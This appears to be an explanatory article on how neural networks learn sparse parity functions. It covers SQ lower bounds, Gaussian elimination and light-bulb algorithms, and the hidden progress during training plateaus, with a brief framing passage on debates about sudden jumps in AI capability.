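# Sparse parity, the staircase property and leap complexity: is a compact rule learned gradually or all at once?

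## What sparse parity is and what it is used to test

Sparse parity is a problem in the theory of machine learning. A learner receives strings of random bits, each with a label, and has to work out the rule behind the labels. A few bits, always in the same positions, multiply together to give the label, and the remaining bits have no effect. Researchers use the problem to study whether a learning system must learn a useful, compact rule (one with a short description) all at once or can learn it gradually. On sparse parity, neural networks usually appear to learn the rule all at once. Half their answers are wrong for most of the training run, and then nearly all of them become right within a short stretch.

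People concerned with the risks of advanced AI ask this question about general reasoning. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares predicts that AI capabilities will at some point leap forward, in part because a "simple logical structure" underlies accurate thinking. *Foom & Doom 1* makes the related argument that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has yet discovered. If such a core exists and AI systems have to acquire it all at once, tests on weaker systems may give little warning.

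### The problem and a worked case

The input is a string of n bits, x₁ to xₙ. Each bit is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the others. A hidden set S contains k of the n positions, where k is much smaller than n, and the label y is the product of the bits in those positions. The label therefore gives the parity of the number of −1s in those positions, +1 if it is even and −1 if it is odd. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) defines the learner's task as recovering S from labelled examples. Some papers write the bits as 0 and 1 and label each string by whether the number of 1s in the hidden positions is odd, which is the same problem in different notation.

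If n = 6 and the hidden set is positions 2, 3 and 5, then y = x₂x₃x₅. Here are four examples, with the answers of a learner who has found positions 2 and 3 but not 5, and answers with x₂x₃.

| Row | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ | x₆ | Label x₂x₃x₅ | Answer x₂x₃ | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | yes |
| B | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | yes |
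| C | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | no |
| D | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | no |

The learner knows two thirds of the rule but scores 50%, the same as a coin toss, and no other use of x₂ and x₃ would do better. Rows B and D differ only in x₅, and their labels are opposite. All 64 possible inputs fall into pairs like this. Any rule that ignores x₅, even one that uses all five other positions, gives both members of a pair the same answer. It therefore gets one right and one wrong in every pair, so its accuracy over all inputs is exactly 50%.

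Adding a wrong position doesn't help. The answer x₂x₃x₄ is correct only when x₄ equals x₅, which is again half the time. In general, the product of the bits in a guessed set has zero correlation with the label unless the set is exactly S. Barak and colleagues conclude that a learner can't tell from the accuracy of a wrong guess which of its positions are correct.

The rule is nevertheless very short. With n = 50 and k = 3 there are 19,600 possible hidden sets, so 15 bits are enough to identify the correct one. Sparse parity therefore separates how long a rule is from how hard it is to find. The difficulty is provable for statistical query learners, a large class of learners that work from noisy averages over the data.

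Sparse parity has stayed in use because the experimenter knows the correct answer in advance, and so knows which weights in a network should grow. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) includes a version with 40 bits and three hidden positions, for a network with 1,000 hidden units and for a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models). *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) uses 20 bits and three hidden positions to check whether a modified training rule spreads a solution over more of the network. The modified rule did, raising a measure of this spread from 0.15 to 0.96 on the larger of two datasets. Accuracy on new examples was perfect both before and after the change.

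### Networks, loss and gradient descent

The networks in most of this research are small. A two-layer network has a row of hidden units. Unit j takes a weighted sum of the input bits, adds a constant bⱼ (the bias), and applies a fixed function σ to the result. The output is a weighted sum of what the units produce:

f(x) = Σⱼ uⱼ σ(wⱼ · x + bⱼ)

Training changes the numbers in w, b and u, which are the network's weights. The most common σ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The sign of f(x) is the predicted label.

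A network of this type has no trouble representing a sparse parity. In the example above, let s = x₂ + x₃ + x₅. The sum s can only be 3, 1, −1 or −3, and the corresponding labels are +1, −1, +1 and −1. The following function produces exactly those labels:

f(x) = −1 + ReLU(s + 3) − 2 ReLU(s + 1) + 2 ReLU(s − 1)

At s = 1, for instance, it gives −1 + 4 − 4 + 0 = −1. Three hidden units compute the last three terms, and a fourth with no input connections can supply the constant. So when a larger network fails to learn a three-bit parity, training has failed to find a solution that the network can represent.

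Training uses a loss, which measures how wrong the output is. The squared loss on one example is (y − f(x))². Another common choice, the hinge loss, is 1 − y·f(x) when that number is positive and zero otherwise, so it penalises outputs that have the wrong sign or are too close to zero. The error is a cruder measure, the fraction of examples on which the predicted sign is wrong. Error and loss often rise and fall together, but gradient descent uses the loss because a slight change in a weight changes the loss smoothly, which is not true of the error.

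The gradient is a list with one number per weight, and each number is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weights = old weights − η × (gradient of the average loss on a batch)

The batch is the group of examples used for one step, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. The gradient is noisy because a batch is only a sample, so the method is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). In online SGD, every step uses a fresh random batch, so there is no fixed training set for the network to memorise.

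Gradient descent follows the slope of the loss at the current weights rather than trying each possible hidden set. At the start, that slope is very small because finding only part of the hidden set does not lower the loss.

### Monomials and the Fourier-Walsh expansion

Breaking a rule into monomials helps measure how much partial credit it offers. A monomial is a product of some of the input bits, such as x₂ or x₁x₄, with the constant 1 counted as the product of no bits. Every function of n bits can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of monomials, called its Fourier-Walsh expansion. The weight on a monomial, called its coefficient, is the correlation between the function and that monomial, which is the average of their product over all inputs.

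O'Donnell, in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, illustrates the expansion with the maximum of two bits, which is +1 unless both bits are −1. The four possible inputs give these products:

| x₁ | x₂ | max | max · x₁ | max · x₂ | max · x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| | average | ½ | ½ | ½ | −½ |

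The bottom row contains the coefficients, so

max(x₁, x₂) = ½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ − ½x₁x₂

Putting in x₁ = x₂ = −1 gives ½ − ½ − ½ − ½ = −1, as it should.

The correlation between two functions with values +1 and −1 is the share of inputs on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. The coefficient ½ on x₁ in the expansion of the maximum therefore means that a learner who answers with x₁ alone is right 75% of the time. For the parity x₁x₂, answering with x₁ or x₂ alone is right only 50% of the time, because the expansion is the single monomial x₁x₂ with coefficient 1, and its correlation with each variable is zero.

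The expansion also splits up the squared loss. Different monomials are uncorrelated, because multiplying two of them leaves another monomial, and a non-constant monomial averages to zero over all inputs. When one squares the difference between the target and the network's output and takes the average, the cross terms vanish. What remains is a sum with one entry per monomial: the squared gap between the target's coefficient and the network's. (This is Parseval's theorem.)

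A network that outputs zero everywhere has a loss of 1 on the maximum function. If it then learned the four terms one after another, the loss would fall from 1 to ¾, ½, ¼ and then 0. On the parity x₂x₃x₅, the entire loss of 1 comes from one monomial. The loss cannot fall below 1 until the output contains some of that monomial, and adding any other term increases it.

### Three senses of "gradual"

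Whether a network learns a compact rule gradually depends on what one measures. The most familiar measure is the learning curve, which tracks the loss during training. Learning is gradual in the loss if the error falls a little at a time, rather than staying almost constant for a stretch of training (a plateau) and then dropping suddenly.

Learning can also be gradual in the weights, meaning that some internal quantity rises steadily and predicts success, whether or not the error is falling. Barak and colleagues use the term "progress measure" for a quantity that depends on the state of training and helps to predict how much longer the network needs. They point out that such measures can be trivial. If a program tries the 20 possible three-bit sets of the worked example in a fixed order, the number of sets it has tried so far is a valid progress measure. A steadily rising progress measure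 therefore rules out memoryless guessing, but it does not by itself show that the system has partly learned the rule.

A network learns a function in stages if it reaches it through simpler functions that each lower the error. Whether such simpler functions exist depends heavily on the target. They exist for the maximum of two bits but not for a single parity. They also exist for x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, whose labels are not limited to +1 and −1. This is a small example of what *The staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2021) calls a staircase function, a sum in which each monomial multiplies the previous one by one new bit. A network that outputs zero has a squared loss of 3 on this example, and each term it learns reduces the loss by 1.

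These three tests apply to any result about how a compact rule is learned. Each has to be checked separately because a run can pass one and fail another. The curves below are sketches, not measurements.

```
One parity: error
 50% |******************************
     |                              *
     |                               *
  0% |                                **********
     +------------------------------------------> steps

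The same run: size of the weights on the hidden positions
high |                                     *****
     |                         ************
     |             ************
 low |*************
     +------------------------------------------> steps

A staircase function with three terms: loss
   3 |*********
     |         *
   2 |          *********
     |                   *
   1 |                    *********
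     |                             *
   0 |                              ************
     +------------------------------------------> steps
```

The top two curves describe one run. Halfway through, the error looks the same as it did at the start, although the weights have already moved well toward the solution. The run is gradual in the weights but not in the loss. It is not gradual in parts either, because no simpler function along the way would have lowered the error. Barak and colleagues recorded this pattern in real networks, where progress showed up in the loss only once the weights on the hidden positions had outgrown all the others.

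The bottom curve falls in stages, but each drop is as abrupt as the one in the top curve. Abbe and colleagues trained a network on functions of 30 input bits. It learned a ten-term staircase function almost perfectly, picking up the terms in order of length, but the same network with the same settings made no progress on the ten-bit monomial alone.

The loss can fall gradually even for a single parity. When Barak and colleagues trained very wide networks with σ(z) = zᵏ in place of the ReLU, using large batches, the plateau disappeared and the error fell from the beginning. This does not contradict the pairing argument, which covers only rules that leave out a hidden bit. An output can mix a small amount of the correct monomial with a lot of noise from wrong ones and still have the right sign slightly more than half the time. In the same comparison, wide ReLU networks kept their plateaus at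 every batch size, and Barak and colleagues left open why the choice of σ makes this difference. The same three-bit parity produces a plateau in one network and a steady decline in another, so the rule's compactness alone does not explain a flat error curve.

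## Why a short rule can be hard to learn by gradient descent

The difficulty of learning a rule depends on its length, the number of examples that determine it, the time the fastest algorithm takes to find it, and the time gradient descent takes. A sparse parity is short, and a few dozen examples determine it. If all the labels are correct, Gaussian elimination finds it almost immediately. Gradient descent can be far slower because it works from averages over examples, which contain very little information about a parity.

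### How many examples determine the rule

With n = 100 and k = 3 there are 161,700 possible hidden sets, so 18 bits are enough to name one. With k = 10 there are about 17 trillion, and 44 bits are enough. A label provides at most one bit of information, so no learner can reliably identify the hidden set from many fewer than 18 examples when k = 3, or 44 when k = 10.

Slightly more examples than that are enough. A wrong set agrees with the label of a random example half the time, so each new example eliminates about half of the wrong sets that remain. After 28 examples, the expected number of wrong three-bit sets that still fit every label is 161,699/2²⁸, or about 0.0006. For k = 10, the expected number is about 0.001 after 54 examples. The number of examples needed grows like k log n.

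These figures don't include computing time. A learner with 54 examples could find the 44-bit rule by testing all 17 trillion ten-bit sets against those examples, but this would be slow.

### Gaussian elimination

The faster method combines examples by multiplying two input strings position by position. The product of their labels is the correct label for the new string. Rows B and D of the six-bit table above are an easy case because they differ only in x₅, so their product has −1 in position 5 and +1 everywhere else. A string with a single −1 has the label −1 if that position belongs to the hidden set, and +1 if it doesn't. The labels of B and D multiply to −1, so position 5 is in the hidden set.

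Gaussian elimination, the standard procedure for solving linear equations, can combine examples to determine whether each position is in the hidden set. If we write +1 as 0 and −1 as 1, and count 1 + 1 as 0, the label is the sum of the hidden bits. Each example is then a linear equation with n unknowns, one for each position. Slightly more than n random examples are nearly always enough to solve for all of them. The number of steps grows as n³, so 100 bits take about a million elementary steps, whether the hidden set has three positions or fifty.

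Elimination uses about 100 examples here, more than the minimum of 28 or 54. Chen, Shu and Zhou (2024), in *Algorithms for Sparse LPN and LSPN Against Low-noise*, point out that nobody knows how to close this gap efficiently. When k = log n, they know of no polynomial-time algorithm that needs far fewer than n examples, even if every label is correct.

### What happens when some labels are wrong

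Errors in the labels break Gaussian elimination. Suppose each label is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. A product of s labels is correct if an even number of them are wrong, and Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, show that the probability of this is

½ + ½(1 − 2η)ˢ

If 10% of labels are wrong, the product of two labels is correct 82% of the time, and the product of ten 55%. Gaussian elimination typically multiplies about 50 examples to isolate one position among 100, and the product of 50 labels is correct 50.0007% of the time.

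One remedy is to repeat the elimination on fresh batches of n examples until a batch contains no errors. With 10% errors, this takes about 38,000 batches for n = 100, which a computer can easily process, but more than 10⁴⁵ for n = 1,000.

Blum and colleagues found a method that scales better. They divide the positions into blocks and multiply pairs of examples that agree on an entire block, which turns the block into +1s. A few rounds of this leave strings with a single −1, each the product of only about √n/2 original examples. At n = 100 that is five examples instead of 50, and the resulting label is correct about 66% of the time. Repeating the procedure and taking a majority vote then shows whether each position belongs to the rule. Finding enough matching pairs requires an enormous number of examples, and both the data and the time grow as 2^O(n/log n). *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear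 Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026) still uses this method as a benchmark, together with a variant by Lyubashevsky. The variant needs only n^(1+γ) examples, for any small constant γ, but takes 2^O(n/log log n) time.

Neither method takes advantage of the hidden set being small. Other algorithms do, by splitting the set into two halves, A and B, of k/2 positions each. Since y is the product of all the hidden bits, y times the bits in A equals the product of the bits in B, except where the label is wrong. For every candidate half, one can write out two lists with one entry per example. The first contains the product of the half's bits, and the second contains that product times y. There are N ≈ n^(k/2) candidate halves. Nearly all pairs of lists are unrelated, but A's second list and B's first list agree on noticeably more than half the examples. Finding this one correlated pair among N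 lists is called the light bulb problem, because it resembles finding two light bulbs that tend to blink together.

Comparing every pair takes N² steps, or about n^k, which is no faster than trying every set. In 2012 Valiant found a faster algorithm, which adds the lists together in random groups, with random signs, and multiplies the two smaller matrices that result. Unusually large entries in the product show which groups contain the correlated pair. Karppa, Kaski and Kohonen (2015), in *A faster subquadratic algorithm for finding outlier correlations*, reduced the time to about N^(2ω/3), where ω is the exponent of matrix multiplication (multiplying two N-by-N matrices takes about N^ω operations). With N = n^(k/2), this is n^(ωk/3) for noisy sparse parity. Chen and colleagues state a sharper bound of (n/k)^(ωk/3).

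When Alman and Zhang (2023) reviewed these algorithms in *Generalizations of Matrix Multiplication can solve the Light Bulb Problem*, the best known upper limit on ω was about 2.37, which makes the exponent for noisy sparse parity 0.79k. In November 2026 OpenAI released a paper that puts ω at exactly 9/4. Maier (2026) describes the paper in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, and Shpilka (2026) gives an outside account of the faster method in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. With ω = 9/4 the exponent falls to 0.75k, compared with k for trying every set. According to OpenAI's paper, no lower value of ω is possible, in which case faster matrix multiplication cannot improve this formula again. However, Alman and Zhang show that other operations can replace matrix multiplication in the light bulb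 problem, including some that compute only part of the matrix product and add errors of their own, so a better algorithm could come from these operations.

When errors are rare, Chen and colleagues use a simpler method. They pick about k/η positions at random, assume these contain the whole hidden set, and run Gaussian elimination on those positions alone. Most attempts fail, but the expected time is about (ηn/k)^k, which is less than earlier methods take when η is between k/n and √(k/n).

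In all these algorithms, the exponent still grows in proportion to k. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) reports that no known algorithm avoids this when k is much smaller than n. Many researchers believe that none exists, and some cryptographic schemes rely on that assumption, but nobody has proved it.

### The statistical query bound

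Some short rules are provably hard to learn for learners that receive only averages. Gradient descent is nearly such a learner, because each entry of the gradient is a batch average of some function of the input and the label. Kearns introduced the statistical query (SQ) model in the 1990s to study these learners. An SQ learner chooses a tolerance τ and a function q(x, y) with values between −1 and 1, then receives a number within τ of the true average of q. Averaging over roughly 1/τ² examples gives this accuracy, so a tolerance of 0.01 corresponds to a batch of about 10,000.

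A correlational statistical query (CSQ) learner can use only functions of the form y·g(x), which measure the correlation between the label and some function of the input. For parities, this restriction doesn't weaken the learner. When y is +1 or −1, any q(x, y) can be written as h(x) + y·g(x), and the average of h(x) doesn't depend on the hidden set, so only y·g(x) contains information about the rule. CSQ and general statistical query learners differ when labels can take other values.

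The lower bound follows from the Fourier-Walsh expansion. If the hidden set is S, then y is the monomial of S, and the average of y·g(x) is the coefficient of g on that monomial. By Parseval's theorem, the squares of the coefficients of g add up to the average of g², which is at most 1. So no more than 1/τ² monomials can have a coefficient larger than τ in absolute value. For every other hidden set, the true average is within τ of zero, so the learner may receive zero instead.

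Suppose it receives zero every time. One query then rules out at most 1/τ² hidden sets, and T queries rule out at most T/τ². To identify the hidden set among all the candidates, the learner needs approximately

T/τ² ≥ (number of possible hidden sets)

For fixed k, the right-hand side grows as n^k. Barak and colleagues conclude that SQ learners cannot do much better than exhaustive search. A query that tests one guessed set, such as g = x₂x₃x₄, has one nonzero coefficient, equal to 1, and rules out only one candidate. A learner can spread g over 10,000 monomials, but their coefficients average no more than 0.01 in size, so the learner needs about 10,000 examples to detect any of them. If each query uses a fresh batch, T/τ² is roughly the total number of examples, and larger batches reduce the number of queries but not that total.

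For 100 input bits, the quantities compare as follows.

| | k = 3 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible hidden sets | 161,700 | 17.3 trillion |
| Bits needed to name the set | 18 | 44 |
| Examples that leave almost no wrong set | 28 | 54 |
| Examples for Gaussian elimination, no label errors | about 100 | about 100 |
| Minimum SQ queries at tolerance 0.01 | 17 | 1.7 billion |

Going from three hidden bits to ten makes the rule only 26 bits longer but multiplies the SQ bound by about 100 million. The bound counts queries, though, and each step of gradient descent uses one query per weight. A two-layer network with 1,000 hidden units and 100 inputs has roughly 100,000 weights. Under the bound, such a network with batches of 10,000 could learn the three-bit parity in a single step but would need at least 17,000 steps for the ten-bit parity. These are minimums, and real training can take much longer.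 They are still low enough for learning small parities to be feasible, and Barak and colleagues trained ordinary networks on parities of up to four bits out of 30.

The argument relies only on counting candidates. As Blum and colleagues note, limits of this kind need no complexity assumptions, so the SQ bound would hold even if P equaled NP.

### What the bound assumes

The bound applies to learners that receive inexact averages and don't know the hidden set in advance. Both conditions matter.

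The problem is hard because the learner is restricted to averages. *Memory-Sample Lower Bounds for Learning Parity with Noise* (2021) observes that the SQ model gives the same bound whether or not the labels contain errors, although Gaussian elimination easily solves the error-free problem. The paper proves a different kind of limit that applies even to learners that examine individual examples. If labels are correct with probability ½ + ε, learning an arbitrary parity requires either memory of order n²/ε or an exponential number of examples.

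The SQ model is also harsher than real training, because the errors in the averages can be the worst possible ones within the tolerance. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved a similar limit for gradient descent with ordinary random noise. For a hidden set chosen at random, they show that

probability of a wrong answer ≥ ½ − (J/σ) · (1/m + C)^¼

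Here m is the batch size, σ is the size of the noise added to the gradient, and J is the total length of the gradients the same network would produce on random labels. C is the average squared correlation between two parities drawn at random. Different parities are uncorrelated, so C is the chance of drawing the same set twice, which is 1 in 161,700 for n = 100 and k = 3. If the batches are large and C is tiny, the network does hardly better than guessing unless J is huge or σ is very small. Abbe and Sandon conclude that noisy gradient descent with large batches can learn k-bit monomials efficiently only if k stays constant as n grows.

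With a batch size of 1, the bracket in the formula is larger than 1 and the limit disappears. Abbe and Sandon show that this exception is real, because the gradient from a single example can contain enough detail for the weights to store that example. They design a network that works like a general-purpose computer, with SGD updates writing data into its memory. Its starting weights set up this computer and don't depend on the hidden set. Trained one example at a time, the network can carry out any efficient learning algorithm, including Gaussian elimination, even with moderate noise in the gradients.

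The general claim that "SGD on neural networks can't learn large parities" is therefore false. But the designer of this network built a learning algorithm into it before training, whereas ordinary networks start with random weights. Showing that the claim holds for ordinary networks requires an argument about those starting weights.

### One fixed parity

The SQ bound also does not explain why, in practice, standard networks fail to learn the product of all n bits once n is moderately large. There is only one such function, so a program that always outputs it has "learned" it without any data.

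Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, prove that this happens for any single large parity, under certain conditions. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and Gaussian starting weights. Training uses the loss −y·f(x) and adds Gaussian noise at every step. A ReLU unit is active when w·x + b is positive, and the gradient for its weights depends on how strongly this on-off pattern correlates with the parity. For random Gaussian w and b = 0, they show that the average squared correlation is below 6e^(−k/4). At k = 100, the typical correlation is therefore less than one in 100,000. The weights then drift almost at random, and useful progress would take a number of steps exponential in k.

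For k = 10 the same formula gives 0.49, which is no restriction. The full theorem needs even larger hidden sets. For a network with 100 hidden units, 2,000 inputs, noise of standard deviation 1 and 1,000 training steps, its condition holds only when the hidden set has about 1,500 positions. The theorem therefore helps explain why networks fail on very large parities, but not why small ones are hard to learn.

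The Gaussian starting weights are essential. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) shows that the same kind of network learns the product of all n bits perfectly in a polynomial number of steps if its starting weights are +1 or −1, chosen at random. One step on the exact average gradient is enough if only the output weights change and the network has at least on the order of n⁴ hidden units.

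A network can learn the parity of all n bits when its starting weights are ±1, because the sum entering each hidden unit then determines the label, up to a sign that is fixed for that unit. To see this, let m be the number of positions where the weight wᵢ and the bit xᵢ have opposite signs. Then w·x = n − 2m, and the product of all the terms wᵢxᵢ is (−1)^m. Abbe and colleagues prove that the network still learns when the starting weights vary randomly around +1 and −1 by an amount of order 1/n. With Gaussian starting weights, m is no longer easy to recover from the sum, and the network does no better than guessing in any polynomial number of steps. The ±1 weights don't give similar help with a sparse parity, because most of the bits in the sum are then irrelevant.

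So the same short rule can take one step or exponentially many, depending on the random numbers from which training starts.

### Flat regions without bad minima

*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can be hard to train even when it has no bad local minima, points where the loss is still high but every small change makes it worse. Bad local minima may therefore not be the reason gradient descent fails on parities.

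Furman and colleagues study tree tensor networks, which pass the inputs up a tree. Each node combines the results from the nodes below it, using a function that is linear in each of them separately. Such a network can represent any parity, so the SQ bound applies. They nevertheless prove that, if some setting of the weights fits the target exactly, every local minimum whose weights are the smallest that produce its output is a perfect solution. They checked this theorem in Lean, a computer proof system. Even without the condition on weight size, a path always leads from an imperfect solution to a lower loss without the loss ever rising.

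The loss surface can be extremely flat. For the product of all n bits, Furman and colleagues examine a point where the network gives both answers equal weight on every input and the gradient is zero. Within a short distance r of that point, the loss can fall by no more than a constant times r^(n/2 + 1). With 64 bits and r = 0.1, this is a constant times 10⁻³³. A network could spend a very long time near such a point even though nothing traps it there. The theorem does not show that training passes close to the point. The theorem is also about tree tensor networks under squared loss, so it is only suggestive for the ReLU networks in most parity experiments.

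## The flat stretch in training and the progress it hides

Ordinary networks learn small sparse parities, usually after a long plateau. Barak and colleagues found that the weights on the hidden positions grow throughout this plateau, at a rate one can calculate in simple cases. Later papers reach seemingly opposite conclusions about whether these partly grown weights are useful.

### What the networks learned

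Barak and colleagues used online SGD to train 15 main configurations. Six were two-layer networks with 10, 100 or 1,000 hidden units and either the ReLU or σ(z) = zᵏ as the activation function. Eight had a single hidden unit whose activation function rises and falls several times, like a sine wave, so that one unit can represent a whole parity. The last multiplied together k weighted sums of the input.

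The experiments covered each configuration with n = 10, 20 and 30, k = 2, 3 and 4, batch sizes from 1 to 1,024, three distributions of starting weights and three losses. A combination counted as solved if, for at least one of four learning rates, at least 5 of 25 runs reached 100% accuracy on a sample of 8,192 inputs. Every combination met this standard within 100,000 steps. On these small problems, the number of steps grew as a power of n with an exponent roughly proportional to k, as the SQ bound does.

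The pass mark is low, since a configuration could pass even if 20 of its 25 runs failed, but failures were rare with large enough batches. Three other configurations were less reliable and needed batches of at least 16. Two were networks with only k hidden units, the minimum for representing the parity. The third was a small transformer, which also needed Adam, a variant of SGD that adjusts the step size separately for each weight.

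Every configuration showed a plateau except the wide networks with σ(z) = zᵏ mentioned earlier, which had 100 or 1,000 hidden units. In separate runs on small, repeated datasets, the networks showed grokking, meaning they fitted the training examples long before they answered new ones correctly.

The networks also learned a three-bit parity of 50 bits when 49% of the training labels were wrong. This makes it very unlikely that they were using a form of Gaussian elimination, which breaks down when labels contain errors. Wrong labels do much less harm to a method that relies on correlations. At a 49% error rate, every correlation with the label shrinks to a fiftieth of its size, so the largest is still the largest.

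### Why random search does not explain the results

A system that guessed at random until it found the answer would produce a flat error curve that suddenly drops. The step counts alone don't rule out random guessing. There are 27,405 ways to choose four positions out of 30, so a program that tried one set per step would also finish within 100,000 steps. The evidence against it comes from the pattern of finishing times.

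In a random search, the first step is as likely to succeed as any later one, so about 1% of runs would finish within the first 1% of the average time, or 10,000 runs in a million. Barak and colleagues ran a million trials, and none finished in far less than the typical time, though some took far longer.

They also trained repeatedly from the same starting weights with different random data. These runs finished at similar times, while runs from different starting weights varied much more. If training were "bouncing around" until it found the answer by chance, the random data would have mattered more.

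If each hidden unit carried out its own random search, a network with 1,000 units would finish about 1,000 times sooner than a network with one. Barak and colleagues also tested this by varying the width from 1 to 3 million units on three-bit parities with inputs of 30, 40 and 50 bits, using 1,000 runs per setting. Training times levelled off at large widths, and extra units mainly made very slow runs less common.

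At a constant learning rate, training slowed down more than a random search would as n increased. The exponent in the power law rose for larger n, whereas it would stay at k if sets were tried at random. The experiments therefore show n^O(k) scaling only for small problems, not that it continues indefinitely. Barak and colleagues suspect this happens because the weights drift from their starting values before enough data has accumulated, which changes the gradient being estimated.

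### How the first gradient reveals the hidden set

The explanation they propose instead is that the average gradient at the start is slightly larger on the hidden positions than on the others. To see why, take a single ReLU unit with every weight equal to 1, an odd number of input bits, and the loss −y·f(x), which falls as the output agrees more with the label. The unit is active when the sum of the bits is positive, so the average gradient for weight i is

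−(average of y · xᵢ · [1 if the sum is positive, 0 if not])

If position i is in the hidden set, xᵢ appears twice in y·xᵢ and cancels because xᵢ² = 1, which leaves a monomial of k − 1 bits. Otherwise, y·xᵢ is a monomial of k + 1 bits.

The unit's on-off pattern equals ½ + ½Maj(x), where the majority function Maj is +1 if most of the bits are +1, and −1 otherwise. The gradient is therefore half the size of Maj's coefficient on the monomial y·xᵢ. Maj has larger coefficients on short monomials than on long ones. Barak and colleagues use the term "Fourier gap" for the difference in size between its coefficients on monomials of k − 1 and k + 1 bits.

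Suppose n = 101 and the hidden set is positions 1 and 2. For the first weight, y·x₁ = x₂, so the relevant number is the correlation between x₂ and the majority. A single bit decides the majority only when the other 100 bits are tied, which happens with probability 0.0796. The coefficient is therefore 0.0796, and the gradient has size 0.0398. For the third weight, y·x₃ = x₁x₂x₃. For a monomial with an odd number j of bits, the exact formula for the size of the coefficient is

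(probability of a tie) × C((n−1)/2, (j−1)/2) / C(n−1, j−1)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With j = 3 this is 0.0796 × 50/4,950, or about 0.0008, so the gradient has size 0.0004. The gradient on each hidden position is 99 times larger than on any other position, and someone who knew the exact average gradient could read off the hidden set immediately.

This is consistent with the fact that a parity over only some of the relevant bits does not reduce the loss. The unit's output already contains a small amount of the correct monomial x₁x₂, along with many other terms, and raising either of the first two weights increases that amount. This lowers the loss, but too slightly to see on a learning curve.

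The signal weakens quickly as k grows. With n = 101 and k = 4, the gradient has size 0.0004 on the hidden positions and 0.000012 elsewhere. The Fourier gap is about 100 times smaller than for k = 2, so detecting it takes a batch about 10,000 times larger. When k is odd, both relevant coefficients of the majority function are zero, because k − 1 and k + 1 are even. The unit then needs a bias, which shifts its activation threshold and makes these coefficients nonzero.

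The gap is undetectable in a single small batch but can become detectable over many steps. With one example per step, each gradient entry in this example is 0, +1 or −1, with a standard deviation of about 0.7, so a signal of 0.04 is lost in the noise. Over many steps, the total signal grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the total noise grows only in proportion to the square root of that number. If the average gradient stayed at its starting value, the signal on the hidden positions would exceed the typical noise after about 320 steps for k = 2 and about 3 million steps for k = 4.

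Barak and colleagues use this observation to prove that two-layer ReLU networks can learn sparse parities. The proof assumes that k is even, that the starting weights are +1 or −1, and that each batch contains on the order of nᵏ examples. With so many examples, one step is enough to reveal the hidden positions. That step replaces the starting weights with the measured gradient, and training then changes only the output weights. The number of hidden units needed depends on k and the desired accuracy but not on n.

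### A network in which the plateau can be calculated

In that proof, training finds the hidden positions in one step, so the proof doesn't describe a long plateau. To analyse one, Barak and colleagues studied a simplified product network. It divides the n input bits into k equal blocks, takes a weighted sum of each block, and multiplies the k sums together. They assumed that each block contains exactly one hidden position.

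With the loss −y·f(x), the average gradient on every irrelevant weight is zero. The weight on a hidden position grows at a rate equal to the product of the other k − 1 relevant weights. If all weights start at 1, the relevant weights stay equal to each other, and each obeys

w′ = w^(k−1)

where w′ is the rate at which w grows. For k = 3 the solution is w = 1/(1 − t), and for k = 4 it is w = 1/√(1 − 2t). Growth is slow at first because the weights are small, and it speeds up as each weight accelerates the others. The solutions become infinite at t = 1 and t = ½. For any k of 3 or more, the share of the total time that passes before the weight reaches w is

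1 − w^(2−k)

The error depends on how large w is relative to the sum of the other terms in its block. If n/k = 100, each block contains 99 irrelevant bits with weight 1, and their sum has a standard deviation of about 10. The hidden bit reliably determines the sign of the block's sum only when w exceeds this. If q is the probability that the hidden bit's term outweighs the irrelevant ones, the error is ½ − ½qᵏ. A normal approximation for q gives the following values.

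| Relevant weight w | q | Time elapsed, k = 3 | Error, k = 3 | Time elapsed, k = 4 | Error, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0% | 50.0% | 0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 0.16 | 50% | 49.8% | 75% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 0.38 | 80% | 47% | 96% | 49% |
| 10 | 0.69 | 90% | 34% | 99% | 39% |
| 20 | 0.96 | 95% | 6% | 99.75% | 8% |
| 30 | 0.997 | 97% | 0.4% | 99.9% | 0.5% |

Most of the fall in error happens after w reaches about √(n/k), which is 10 in this example. By then, 90% of the training time has passed for k = 3, and 99% for k = 4. Barak and colleagues prove more generally that when k is at least 3, the share of training time with an error above 49% approaches 100% as the blocks get larger. No randomness enters after the start, so the sudden drop comes entirely from weights reinforcing each other's growth.

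Whether the growth looks steady depends on what one plots. For k = 3, w takes half the run to go from 1 to 2 and then rises sharply, so its graph looks almost as sudden as a graph of the error. But 1/w falls in a straight line from 1 to 0. Someone who knew the hidden set could extend that line at the halfway point, when the error is still 49.8%, to predict exactly when training will finish.

### Where the theorems fall short of the experiments

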